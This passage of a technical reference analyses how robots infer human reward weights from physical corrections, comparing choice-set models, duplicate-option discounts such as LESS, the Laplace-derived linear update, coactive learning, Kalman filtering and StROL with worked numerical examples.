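| Rejected option | Probability | Difference from H | Contribution to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (planned) | 0.314 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.126, −0.063) |
| K (harder push) | 0.172 | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.052, 0.069) |
| U (upward push) | 0.257 | (0.6, 0.0) | (0.154, 0.000) |

By choosing H over R, the person accepted a less direct path. Taken alone, this is evidence that directness matters less to them. But they also stopped short of K, which would have brought the cup lower but required a long detour. The robot can explain that only if they care somewhat about directness. The two contributions nearly cancel, so the robot learns that the person wants the cup lower and learns almost nothing about directness. If K is missing from the set and the other three remain, the step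 becomes (0.338, −0.076), and the robot again reduces the weight it gives to directness.

In this way, a larger choice set can protect the weight on a feature that the person changed only because they had to. Under the pairwise reading, every change between R and H counts as something the person wanted, so the weight has no such protection.

The protection depends on assumptions that the robot cannot check from the push alone. It requires that the person could have pushed harder but chose not to, which may be false if their arm was already at full stretch. U contributes most to closeness, but someone who thinks a cup is too high has probably never considered lifting it further. The near-perfect cancellation is also specific to these numbers.

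A robot can get some of this effect without computing the average over a whole set. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that generates noisy deformations of a trajectory and trains its reward model to score the person's correction above them. Each comparison is still between two trajectories, but the deformations can include options like K. If the cup robot compares H with R, K and U separately, preferring H each time, and adds up the three gradients, the step is (0.400, 0.051), and the robot again keeps its weight on directness. The drawback is that the robot counts one push as three independent pieces of evidence.

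### What happens when the person is nearly perfect

The three updates in the cup example differ when β is 1, but they match when β is high, provided that the robot takes only its first step.

As β grows, the choice formula puts increasing probability on the option with the highest reward under the current weights. That option is R, because the robot planned R by searching for the highest-reward trajectory. If no other option ties with R, E[Φ] tends to Φ(ξ_R), and the gradient divided by β tends to Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), the feature difference in the linear update rule. This holds for any finite set that contains both trajectories, so it covers the pairwise and local-set readings.

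| β | Pair: gradient divided by β | All four: gradient divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.220, −0.110) | (0.228, 0.006) |
| 10 | (0.352, −0.176) | (0.377, −0.156) |
| 30 | (0.399, −0.200) | (0.400, −0.199) |

The protection for directness has mostly disappeared by β = 10. At that value, the robot assumes that people choose almost perfectly. If its current estimate of the weights is (0, 1), it is almost certain that nobody would choose K, so it learns almost nothing when a person turns K down.

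The same linear update is compatible with different assumed alternatives. Losey and colleagues began with the set of all trajectories, while Jeon and colleagues interpret the earlier improvement method as a choice between two trajectories. The update a robot uses therefore does not reveal which alternatives its designers had in mind.

The readings again give different updates if the robot takes further steps on the same push. Suppose β is large and the weights have reached (2, 1), where K has the highest reward at 2.1 and H has 1.9. With all four options, the gradient divided by β is close to (−0.3, 0.4). This is H minus K, and it moves the weights back towards directness. With the pair, H is already the better option, so the gradient is close to zero and the overshoot remains. Applying the linear rule to the original pair again would add another (0.4, −0.2) and increase the overshoot.

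### Why one push has no best-fitting weights

When the robot compares only two trajectories, it cannot avoid choosing a step size by solving for the weights that make the push most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate), because no such weights exist. The probability of H against R is 1/(1 + exp(−β·θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)))), which keeps rising toward one, without reaching it, as θ moves further along the feature difference.

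*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) gives a general condition, called separation, under which no finite estimate of the weights exists. The method subtracts the features of each rejected option from those of the chosen one, and pools these differences over all the observed choices. The data are separated if some change to the weights raises at least one of the resulting reward gaps and lowers none. Otherwise the data have overlap, and a finite estimate exists. The paper shows that one linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation, can check which case holds.

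For a single push, the gradient is zero only if Φ(ξ_H) equals E[Φ], an average in which every option has a positive weight. The features of the chosen trajectory must therefore lie strictly inside the convex hull of the options' features, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around them. (If the options' features all lie on a line, "inside" means between the two outermost points.) *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) gives a similar convex-hull condition for choices between two outcomes, and *A local approach to estimation in discrete loglinear models* (2015) credits one for tables of counts to Fienberg and Rinaldo.

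H fails the condition because it is a corner of the hull. Mixtures of R, K and U that reach H's closeness of 0.6 have a directness of at most 0.56, while H has 0.7. R, K and U are also corners, so no single choice among these four trajectories has a finite best fit.

This set is not unusual. If some weights make an option uniquely best, scaling up those weights moves the option's predicted probability toward 1. A single push can therefore give the robot finite best-fit weights only if no non-zero weights would make the chosen option uniquely best.

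Replacing the exponential with another smooth curve, such as the normal cumulative distribution function that Wang and Fitzgerald use for corrections, does not help either. Sablica and colleagues prove that the condition is the same whenever every increase in the reward gap raises the probability of the choice.

More pushes can produce overlap, but only if they conflict to some degree. Suppose the person faces the pair four times, chooses H three times and leaves R alone once. The best fit then gives H a probability of 75 per cent, which at a β of 1 requires 0.4a − 0.2b = 1.10, where a is the weight on closeness and b the weight on directness. The fit is finite but not unique. Weights (a, b) of (2.75, 0) and (3.25, 1) fit equally well, because the likelihood depends only on 0.4a − 0.2b.

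### What a prior adds

A prior solves the problem by penalising weights far from the robot's earlier estimate. If the prior is a bell curve centred on (0, 1), one pair of weights is always the best compromise between the prior and the push. How much the choice set matters then depends on how strong the prior is.

With a prior variance of 1, the estimated weights are (0.21, 0.90) for the pair and (0.21, 1.02) for all four options, and the robot would still plan R in either case. With a variance of 1,000, the prior barely constrains the estimate, and the weights are (8.1, −3.1) for the pair and (13.2, 15.6) for all four.

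The robot concludes from the pair that the person dislikes direct paths. It would now plan K, so a modest press on the arm makes the cup take a long detour and then skim the table. With all four options, the weights are also large, but both are positive and the robot plans H. With a pair, a weak prior makes the robot overconfident and also lets the weights move as far as they can in the only direction the pair provides.

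### Counting the same option twice

The extra options that protect directness also create a problem, because the average E[Φ] depends on how many times each kind of option appears in the set, and nobody knows the right number for a push. Suppose the robot builds its set by sampling displacements, and two of them lead to K. The person had the same choice as before, but the step changes from (0.228, 0.006) to (0.150, 0.064).

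| Copies of K in the set | Step in closeness | Step in directness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.228 | +0.006 |
| 2 | +0.150 | +0.064 |
| 6 | −0.016 | +0.188 |
| 10 | −0.093 | +0.246 |

With six copies, the update to the closeness weight changes sign. The person pressed the cup towards the table, but the robot lowered the weight on being near the table. It expected harder pushes, so it interpreted the actual push as a request to stay higher.

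Copies of the chosen option have a milder effect. Counting H twice gives (0.181, 0.005), which has the same direction as the original step but is about a fifth shorter. The pairwise reading is less sensitive to copies, because duplicating R or H changes the length of its step but never its direction.

The Boltzmann formula is a version of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959, and it has the independence property described earlier. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) recounts that Debreu raised this objection with a counterexample in 1960. Economists usually discuss a few distinct products, so an analyst can merge the duplicates by hand. Robot trajectories form a continuum, so there is no such list of distinct options.

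### Discounting options that resemble others

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's score by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(Φ(ξ), Φ(ξ′)).

The function s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. It is highest when the features are identical and falls off along a bell curve as they diverge. The sum covers all trajectories in the set, including ξ itself.

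The proposal adapts an idea from economics, the attribute rule, which treats each option as a bundle of attributes. A person first chooses an attribute and then one of the options that has it. Bobu and colleagues count a trajectory's whole list of features as its single attribute, so ten trajectories with exactly the same features share one portion of probability. They then soften the rule so that trajectories with similar features also share part of their probability. They call the model LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It measures similarity with a bell curve, whose width determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. The researchers set the width automatically to the value that best describes the spread of a sample of trajectories.

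One experiment compared the Boltzmann formula with LESS on people choosing routes across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a route to the left of the obstacle, an equally long one to the right, and a bad route that served as an attention check. In this group, 47.5 per cent chose the left. A second group of 37 saw two additional routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann formula implies that the share choosing the left would fall to 23 per cent, while LESS implies that it would stay at 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann figure (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS figure (p = 0.4).

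This is good evidence that people do not treat three similar routes as three separate reasons to go right, but weaker evidence for the particular formula. The researchers obtained the LESS figure by assigning the three right-hand routes a crowding of exactly three, so the experiment did not test whether the bell curve matches how people judge similarity. The sample of 37 people was also too small to establish whether the drop from 47.5 to 41 per cent was real.

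LESS changes only the probabilities inside E[Φ] in the gradient, because the crowding of an option does not depend on θ. If the bell curve is very narrow, two exact copies of K share the portion that one K had, and the cup robot's step returns to (0.228, 0.006). With a wider curve, at a width of 0.3 in the units of the cup table, the step is (0.185, 0.039) with one K and (0.178, 0.050) with two. The duplicate matters much less than without LESS, but the step for the original four options also changes, because K has few neighbours and so gains influence relative to R and U, which are close together. The designer now has to decide how alike two options must be to count as one, instead of how many copies of each option to count. LESS does not change the convex-hull condition, because every option keeps a positive probability.

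### Does the discount improve what a robot learns?

Bobu and colleagues first simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from people who followed LESS and another 1,200 from people who followed the Boltzmann formula, then ran both kinds of inference on each. Inference worked better when the robot's model matched the simulated person. This is expected, so the case for LESS depends on the route-choosing study.

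The simulations also showed that a Boltzmann robot learns too little from a demonstration whose features many other trajectories share, as the cup robot does when H appears twice. It learns too much from a demonstration with unusual features. This happened to help in one case, where the demonstrations pointed to two different objectives and the unusual ones supported the correct one. The unusual ones influenced the Boltzmann robot most, while the LESS robot gave all the demonstrations similar influence and remained undecided.

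The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm through three mug-carrying tasks: staying close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's body. No robot can list all the trajectories of such an arm, so they drew ten random samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, to stand in for the full set. They measured how much the robot's conclusions varied between samples. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions with samples of up to 100 trajectories, with no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. The table task supported the same trend, but in the third task the methods differed only at 1,000.

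When the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed and the Boltzmann robot was more consistent. They suggest that a dozen demonstrations are likely to include at least one unusual one, which then dominates the Boltzmann inference in every sample. This would make the robot's estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate. The participants' true reward weights were unknown, so the experiment could not show which method was more accurate.

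These were complete demonstrations rather than pushes. The set of displacements available from one push is much smaller, so a robot can sample it more thoroughly, and the benefit of LESS at small sample sizes may be less important for corrections. But a push often produces trajectories that differ only slightly, and the similarity measure has the most effect on those.

LESS also depends on the robot having the right features, including ones that don't affect the reward, because these can still affect which options a person sees as alike. For example, two routes may have the same closeness and directness but pass on opposite sides of a vase. Bobu and colleagues simulated people whose sense of similarity included two features unknown to the robot, and LESS still did better than the Boltzmann formula. They are cautious about this result, because if hidden features made every option look distinct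 to the person, the Boltzmann formula would be close to correct.

### Other responses to the duplicate problem

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the duplicate problem for language models, where an algorithm fits a reward to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. They prove that adding a near-duplicate, or "approximate clone", can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. Their remedy also gives crowded options less weight, but it measures crowding differently. It weights each answer by the fraction of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. When a near-copy is added, it and the original mostly split the original's share, and the other weights barely change. They prove that the weighted method is robust to clones, assuming that people's rewards vary smoothly and that the data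 contain enough comparisons of every pair.

The researchers illustrate the theorem with descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-copies of descriptions, the topic that the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers do not claim to know how common such near-copies are in practice.

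This shows that duplicates can also affect methods that use pairs. Each comparison has only two options, so its normaliser cannot contain extra copies, but the copies change how often each kind of answer appears in a comparison. This causes trouble when people disagree and the method fits one reward to all of them. With a single person who follows the choice formula, enough comparisons lead to the true rewards regardless of duplicates. A robot that learns from one owner's pushes as a series of pairs is therefore fairly safe, but one that pools a whole household's pushes into one set of weights could have the same problem.

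A different response is to replace the Boltzmann formula with a random-utility model, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions. In such a model, the person always picks the option that seems best, but random errors affect how good each one seems. If the errors are independent and follow one particular distribution, the result is the Boltzmann formula. If similar trajectories have similar errors, adding near-copies of a trajectory does little to raise the probability that the person picks one of them. The designer then has to specify how the errors are related, which again requires judging how similar the trajectories are.

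*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) changes the human model to allow for people who make the same mistake repeatedly, and does not address duplicates. It also argues that a model that cannot explain what people do when their reward is known cannot recover the reward from what they do, a point that applies to all these proposals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the learned reward. In its experiments, which used demonstrations, the reward error fell steadily as the model came closer to the person's actual behaviour. If the same holds for pushes, even a rough correction for similarity is worth making.

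## From the choice model to the one-line gradient rule

The linear update rule compares two trajectories and contains no sum over alternatives, but Losey and colleagues derive it from a likelihood in which the person chose among every possible trajectory. One of the derivation's several approximations removes most of the information about the trajectories the person rejected.

### Separating planning from learning

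The derivation begins with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that cannot observe the full state. The state consists of the arm's position and speed, x, and the hidden reward weights, θ. The robot's actions are its torques u_r, and its observations are the person's torques u_h. At each moment the reward is θ·φ(x) − λ‖u_h‖², where φ(x) contains the feature scores of a single state.

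A push gives the robot information about θ, but it also moves the arm and reduces the reward. An ideal robot would account for all three effects, but that takes too much computation to do during a push. With seven joints and three features, the state has 17 dimensions, and Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not solve a four-dimensional toy problem exactly within a second.

The first approximation, as mentioned earlier, is to plan as if θ were about to become known. If b(θ) is the robot's current belief, the value of a torque becomes

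Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ)·Q(x, u_r; θ) dθ,

an average of the values the torque would have if each θ were the true one. This is the QMDP approximation. Because such a robot never acts in order to learn, the problem splits in two. Planning uses the current belief, and Bayes' rule updates that belief after each push. The robot also plans as if nobody were going to help it, which the researchers consider desirable.

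The second approximation replaces the belief with a single estimate θ̂, the most probable weights given the pushes so far. This affects planning less than it might seem to. Because the reward is linear in θ, a fixed trajectory's average reward over the belief equals its reward at the belief's average weights. If the cup robot gives (0, 1) a probability of 90 per cent and (1, 1) a probability of 10 per cent, each trajectory has the same expected reward as it would under weights of (0.1, 1). A robot that kept only the average would pick the same trajectory as one that kept the whole belief. The most probable weights can differ from the average, but the two coincide when the belief is a bell curve. The approximation loses information that matters for learning, because a single set of weights doesn't include how sure the robot is of them.

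The third approximation replaces policies, which specify a torque for every state, with trajectories. The robot follows its planned trajectory with impedance control and learns from corrected trajectories using the likelihood that includes the effort penalty.

### Removing the normaliser

That likelihood still has a normaliser, an integral over all trajectories, and the integral depends on θ. Laplace's method approximates such integrals. It replaces the exponent with a quadratic function, which turns the integrand into a bell curve whose area has a known formula. Losey and colleagues build the quadratic around the planned trajectory ξ_R and arrive at

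P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − θ·Φ(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

The reward of the planned trajectory now stands in for the whole integral.

The last ingredient is a prior, a bell curve centred on the starting weights θ̂⁰ with variance α. Assuming that the pushes are independent once θ is known, the logarithms of their likelihoods add up. The effort penalty does not contain θ, so it drops out, and the best estimate maximises

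Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖²/(2α),

where the sum runs over the pushes so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂⁰ plus α times the sum of the feature differences. The robot can compute this one push at a time:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

The step size α is therefore the variance of the prior, so a designer who picks α is also assuming how far the person's weights are likely to be from the starting weights.

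The approximate log-likelihood is a straight line in θ, and adding a straight line to the logarithm of a bell curve moves the curve without narrowing it. After a hundred pushes, the variance of the robot's belief would still be α, and the hundredth push would move the estimate as far as the first. Evidence makes the estimate more certain in most statistical problems, but here the approximation has removed the curvature of the log-likelihood, which would have narrowed the belief.

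### What the expansion leaves out

The check of the Laplace step that follows, including its numbers, is this reference's own working and does not come from the paper.

Write r(ξ) for θ·Φ(ξ), and let d be the difference between a trajectory and the planned one. Let g be the gradient of the reward at ξ_R, meaning the direction in which a small change to the planned trajectory raises its reward fastest. Let M = 2λI − ∇²r, where ∇²r is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at ξ_R and I is the identity matrix. To second order, the exponent in the normaliser is

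r(ξ_R) + gᵀd − ½dᵀMd.

If M is positive definite, so that the exponent falls away in every direction, the integral has a closed form. Subtracting its logarithm gives the log-likelihood

r(ξ_H) − r(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² − ½gᵀM⁻¹g + ½log|M|,

plus a constant. The published approximation lacks the last two terms.

Leaving out the term with g is harmless at θ = θ̂, where g is zero because the robot chose ξ_R as the best trajectory for θ̂. For any other θ there are usually better trajectories nearby, so g is usually not zero. The quantity ½gᵀM⁻¹g is the most a person with weights θ could have gained by pushing, after subtracting the effort. Including the term would therefore lower the probability of weights under which the person passed up a large gain.

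A case with one dimension shows the effect. Let y be how far a person lowers the cup below its planned height. Each unit of y adds one unit of closeness, the starting weight on closeness is 0, and λ is 0.5. The person lowers the cup by 1. Here g = θ and M = 1, so apart from constants the two log-likelihoods are:

- θ, under the published approximation
- θ − θ²/2, with the missing term restored.

The second expression peaks at θ = 1. A person with weight θ gains θy − y²/2 from lowering the cup by y, which is greatest at y = θ. Someone with a weight of 10 would typically have lowered it by about 10, so a push of 1 is strong evidence against that weight. The first expression has no peak, and it is higher at a weight of 10 than at a weight of 1. It is also no longer a proper probability, because a likelihood summed over all possible pushes should give the same total for every θ, and here the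 total at θ = 3 is 90 times the total at θ = 0.

The prior then has to do all the work of keeping the estimate finite.

| Prior variance α | Estimate from the linear rule | Estimate with the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.91 |

When the robot takes one short step from θ̂, the two estimates nearly agree, so the omission would be hard to notice. This holds in general because the missing term is quadratic in g, so its value and slope are both zero at θ̂.

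The term ½log|M|, however, generally has a nonzero slope at θ̂. Suppose the robot has a second feature, straightness, equal to −y²/2, with a starting weight of 1, so that M is now 2. Any push lowers straightness by y²/2, so the linear rule reduces its weight after every push. The fuller expression has a slope of −y²/2 + 1/4 for that weight, which is positive for pushes smaller than about 0.71. A small push is then evidence that the person cares about straightness, because someone who cared less would have strayed further from the path on average. K protected directness in the same way in the cup example, but the linear rule omits this protection. The effect shrinks when the robot assumes that people choose more reliably, as the earlier limit of large β suggests.

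Restoring both terms would not make the likelihood exact, because a quadratic describes the reward well only near the planned trajectory. A feature such as passing over a laptop can change abruptly a short distance away. For some values of θ, M may not be positive definite, and then the formula fails.

### How replanning limits the weights

Robots using the linear rule don't learn absurdly large weights, even though the approximate likelihood rewards ever larger ones. This is partly because they replan after each push, which changes the next comparison.

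To see this in the one-dimensional case, suppose the weight on straightness is fixed at 1 and the person's true weight on closeness is 1. The best plan for an estimate θ̂ lowers the cup by θ̂, and the person wants it lowered by 1. Because pushing takes effort, each push moves the cup only half the remaining distance. The prior variance is 1, and the person makes no errors.

| Pushes so far | Linear rule, replanning each time | Linear rule, original plan kept | Missing term restored |
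|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

With replanning, the linear rule reaches the right answer faster than the fuller expression, which stays partly tied to its prior. As the plan approaches what the person wants, their pushes get smaller, and so the updates do too. If the robot keeps comparing pushes with the original plan, the linear rule's estimate grows without limit. The last column is the same with or without replanning because the fuller expression already accounts for how far a person with each weight would have pushed.

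The four cup trajectories behave similarly. With a step size of 0.6, the robot plans H after two pushes from R to H, and the person can stop. If the robot kept returning to R and the person had to push it down to H four times, the weights would reach (0.96, 0.52) and the robot would plan K.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives a general argument that limits how fast the weights grow. The planned trajectory has the highest reward under θ̂, so the corrected one cannot score higher, and θ̂·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) is at most zero. Each update is therefore perpendicular to the current weights or points partly against them, so it increases their squared length by at most its own squared length. If every feature list has length at most B and the step size is 1, the weights' length is at most 2B√T after T updates from zero. Without replanning, it could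 grow in proportion to T.

This argument holds only if the planner finds the best trajectory overall, but planners for robot arms usually search for a local optimum. If a push moves the arm into a region the planner missed, the corrected trajectory may already score higher than the plan, and the update can then directly increase the length of the weight vector.

### The same rule from a promise of improvement

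Shivaswamy and Joachims proved this as part of a theory that has nothing to do with Boltzmann-rational people. They call the setting coactive learning. In each round a system proposes something, such as a ranking of search results, and the user returns a version that is better but not necessarily the best. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with weights of zero and adds the feature difference between the returned version and the proposed one. It is the linear update rule with a step size of 1. (From a start at zero, any positive step size would lead to the same proposals, because it only rescales the weights.)

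The guarantee concerns the regret in each round. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap in reward between the proposal and the best possible one. For a person with weights (1, 1) who finds the cup robot planning R, a push to H closes the whole gap to the best of the four trajectories, and a push to K closes half of it. Shivaswamy and Joachims then show that the average regret over T rounds is at most

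2B‖θ‖/(κ√T),

where θ holds the user's true weights. The proof is short. Multiplying the learned weights by θ gives the total true reward that the corrections added. This product cannot exceed the length of θ times the length of the learned weights, which is at most 2B√T. Since the corrections recovered at least a fraction κ of the total regret, that regret is at most 2B√T·‖θ‖/κ, and dividing by T gives the bound. Corrections that fall short of the promise, including ones that make things worse, add a term equal to their average shortfall divided by κ. The algorithm does not need to know κ.

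The guarantee requires no normaliser, no choice set beyond the two trajectories, and no assumption about how errors are distributed, so it justifies the linear rule despite the problems with the Laplace step. However, it is weak for someone with a robot arm. Regret in any round is at most 2B‖θ‖ anyway, so the bound is informative only once T exceeds 1/κ². That takes more than four rounds if each correction closes half the gap, and more than a hundred if it closes a tenth. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, although their worst case introduces a new, unrelated feature in every round.

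The evidence that people provide improvements comes from web search. The researchers took the results that 16 students had clicked, moved them to the top of the list, and asked assessors whether the new ranking was better. It was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. For most of the rest, the ranking had not changed. A push on a robot's arm is harder to aim than a click, so the share of harmful corrections could well be larger.

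*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied coactive learning to robot arms. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), people could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list on a touch screen, move one waypoint on a computer, or hold the arm's wrist and move the waypoint by hand. Users first watched the proposed motion in a simulator, because an untrained robot's proposals might be far from acceptable. The researchers tested the method on 35 household and 16 grocery checkout tasks, and report that a few corrections, taking a few minutes, were enough to train the robot. They argue that it is difficult to show an arm with many joints the ideal motion, but easy to improve a bad one.

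Their robots used each correction to do better on the next attempt, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues apply the same rule while the arm is still moving. For pushes, the size of the improvement also matters. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, study experts who can make only small, local changes. They measure the expert's effort and prove bounds on its average when the learner uses the perceptron. In their experiments the perceptron was quite effective, and passive-aggressive updates, which adapt the size of each step to the example, brought no significant gain.

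Wang and Fitzgerald also assume only that each correction is an improvement, but they train a non-linear value function instead of a weighted sum, using 876 corrections from 120 people. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the coactive rule differently, as the derivative of a convex loss, and obtains the same worst-case rate.

### Maximum margin planning

An older method, maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), leads to nearly the same update. An expert demonstrates a trajectory, and the robot looks for weights that make the demonstration score higher than every alternative by some margin. A loss function sets a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Losey and colleagues point out that their rule is analogous to the online form of this method without the loss function, with the corrected trajectory in place of the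 demonstration.

Without the loss function, the method in effect maximises

θ·Φ(ξ_H) − max θ·Φ(ξ),

where the maximum runs over all trajectories. At the current estimate, the trajectory that attains the maximum is the robot's plan ξ_R, so the gradient is Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), exactly the linear update. But the planned trajectory inside the maximum changes with θ. The expression can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero whenever ξ_H is the best trajectory. In the one-dimensional case with straightness fixed at a weight of 1, a cup lowered by 1 makes the expression −(θ − 1)²/2, which peaks at 1 as it should.

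When both methods use the same choice set, the logarithm of the normaliser, divided by β, approaches this same maximum as β grows. Replanning recomputes the maximum after every push, so it restores a version of the term that the expansion around ξ_R left out. This version assumes nearly perfect choices, ignores effort, and acts only from one push to the next.

Without the loss function, weights of zero would satisfy the condition perfectly, because every trajectory would score the same. A robot that starts from sensible weights and takes moderate steps is unlikely to reach zero weights, but nothing else in the objective prevents it.

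### What the experiments say about the rule

In the point-robot simulation, the linear rule did slightly worse than the fuller QMDP solution when the simulated person followed the model. Losey and colleagues also simulated a person who steered the robot back to the ideal path whenever it strayed too far. With this person, the QMDP solution learned faster and again had less regret, mainly because the person needed to correct it at one fewer moment. The researchers call the difference between the two methods negligible compared with their gap to impedance control.

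Two features of the set-up favour the linear rule. First, the researchers chose the step size so that the rule's first estimate matched the fuller solution's first belief, but a designer without the fuller solution would have to guess the step size. Second, there is only one unknown weight, so an update can differ from the correct one in size but hardly in direction.

In the ten-person study, the impedance arm ran the same algorithm as the learning arm but with learning switched off, so the difference in results comes from the learning. The effects were large. The F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, was 86.3 for total force and 75.5 for interaction time. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant less effort, participants gave the learning arm 5.10 and the impedance arm 1.25. For collaboration, they gave the two arms 4.80 and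 1.80. Participants attempted every task twice, and on the second attempt they did marginally better with the impedance arm and no better with the learning arm, which may mean that the impedance arm is easier to get used to.

The study provides strong evidence that an arm should learn from pushes, but little evidence about which likelihood it should use. Each task had one weight to learn, so the linear rule, the pairwise reading and the local-set reading would all have moved it in the same direction. The two papers on the study also differ on the measure used to bend trajectories, which is based on acceleration in Bajcsy and colleagues' paper and on velocity in the later one.

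### Keeping track of uncertainty

A robot that never grows more certain treats every push alike. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, address this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ, and each measurement is the list of feature counts of the corrected trajectory. Their update is

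θ̂ ← θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

The only change to the linear rule is that a matrix K, the Kalman gain, replaces the number α. The gain depends on a covariance matrix P, which describes how uncertain the robot is about each weight and how its errors in different weights are related. It also depends on a matrix H, which describes how the feature counts of the best trajectory would change if θ changed. The robot changes the weights more when P is large and less when the filter assumes that corrections are noisy. P shrinks after each correction, but the filter also adds a small "process noise" to P to allow for people whose preferences drift.

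H recovers some of what the Laplace step lost, because it encodes what a person with different weights would have done. In the one-dimensional case, the likelihood with its missing term restored is a Kalman update. Losey and O'Malley's filter differs only in assuming that the person always means to show the best trajectory and misses it only through random noise, with no effort penalty. Suppose people consistently push half as far as they would like, as in the table above. A filter with starting variance and measurement noise of 1, and no process noise, then reaches only 0.63 after eight pushes, whereas the linear rule with replanning had practically reached 1. The filter's shrinking gain averages out random errors, but it also slows recovery from a consistent bias.

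The researchers anticipated biased corrections and simulated them. A robot carrying coffee had to learn whether to pass over a laptop or across a table. The simulated person moved only the waypoint furthest from the ideal path, which violates the filter's assumptions. The researchers drew from 48 arrangements of the laptop, table and starting position, and ran the filter and the preference perceptron 100 times each. They set the perceptron's step size to the filter's average gain, so the filter had no advantage in overall learning speed. The filter came closer to the true weights and had lower regret. The simulations used only two features, and the study involved no people.

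Knowing its uncertainty also lets the robot choose informative arrangements and plan cautiously, which a single estimate does not allow. In one version, the robot chose the arrangement in which the next correction would reduce P the most. It learned nothing from an arrangement in which the laptop was so far from the path that no small push changed the laptop's feature count. This version did especially well when the robot already knew one weight and was unsure of the other. After the corrections end, a cautious robot can consider weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and plan for the least favourable set. If someone has pushed the arm away from a laptop near a table, such a robot also avoids the table until it knows more.

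The formula for the covariance P uses H and the assumed noise but not the correction itself, so the robot can calculate in advance how much it will learn. For the same reason, two contradictory corrections reduce P about as much as two that agree, which makes P an incomplete measure of the robot's uncertainty.

### Changing the rule so that it converges

The gain adjusts how far the robot moves. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, ask a more basic question, which is whether a given push moves the estimate closer to the true weights at all. They treat learning as a dynamical system, in which the estimate θ̂ is the moving state and the true weights θ are the point where it should come to rest. If e = θ − θ̂ is the current error and s is the step the robot takes, the error shrinks when

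‖s‖² < 2e·s.

The step must point at least roughly towards the true weights and not be too long. The researchers use "basin of attraction" for the set of human actions that produce such a step.

In the one-dimensional case, suppose the person moves the cup by c times the distance to where they want it. With a step size of α, the error shrinks only if αc is less than 2. When α is 1, this means the push must leave the cup closer to its target than before, so any overshoot must be smaller than the original distance. If α is 1 and c is 2.5, the error changes sign and grows by half with each push. Mehta and colleagues describe a robot that behaves this way, alternating between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it because the person overcorrects.

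Their method, StROL, uses a neural network to add a correction to the linear rule so that more pushes satisfy the condition. Before the robot works with anyone, the researchers draw true weights from a prior, simulate people who try to teach those weights with noisy pushes, and train the network to make ‖s‖² − 2e·s as negative as possible on average. The correction is never longer than the original step, so it can lengthen, shorten or turn the step but cannot reverse it. According to the paper, an unlimited correction could pull every estimate towards the expected weights and prevent people from teaching anything else.

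The condition measures distance to one particular θ, although scaling all the weights by a positive number leaves the plan unchanged. For the cup, weights of (3, 3) produce the same plan as (1, 1), but they are further from (1, 1) than the robot's starting weights of (0, 1) are. StROL therefore has to learn the scale of the weights as well as their direction, and the prior supplies the scale.

100 simulated people taught a robot arm to reach for either a cup or a plate and avoid the other. StROL had lower regret than the plain gradient rule both when people behaved as in training and when they were noisier. When the prior was wrong, the two did about equally well (p = 0.40). In a driving simulation, StROL's advantage over the plain rule was not significant once the noise and bias exceeded those in training (p = 0.051). An incorrect prior seems to remove StROL's advantage without making it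 much worse than the rule it modifies.

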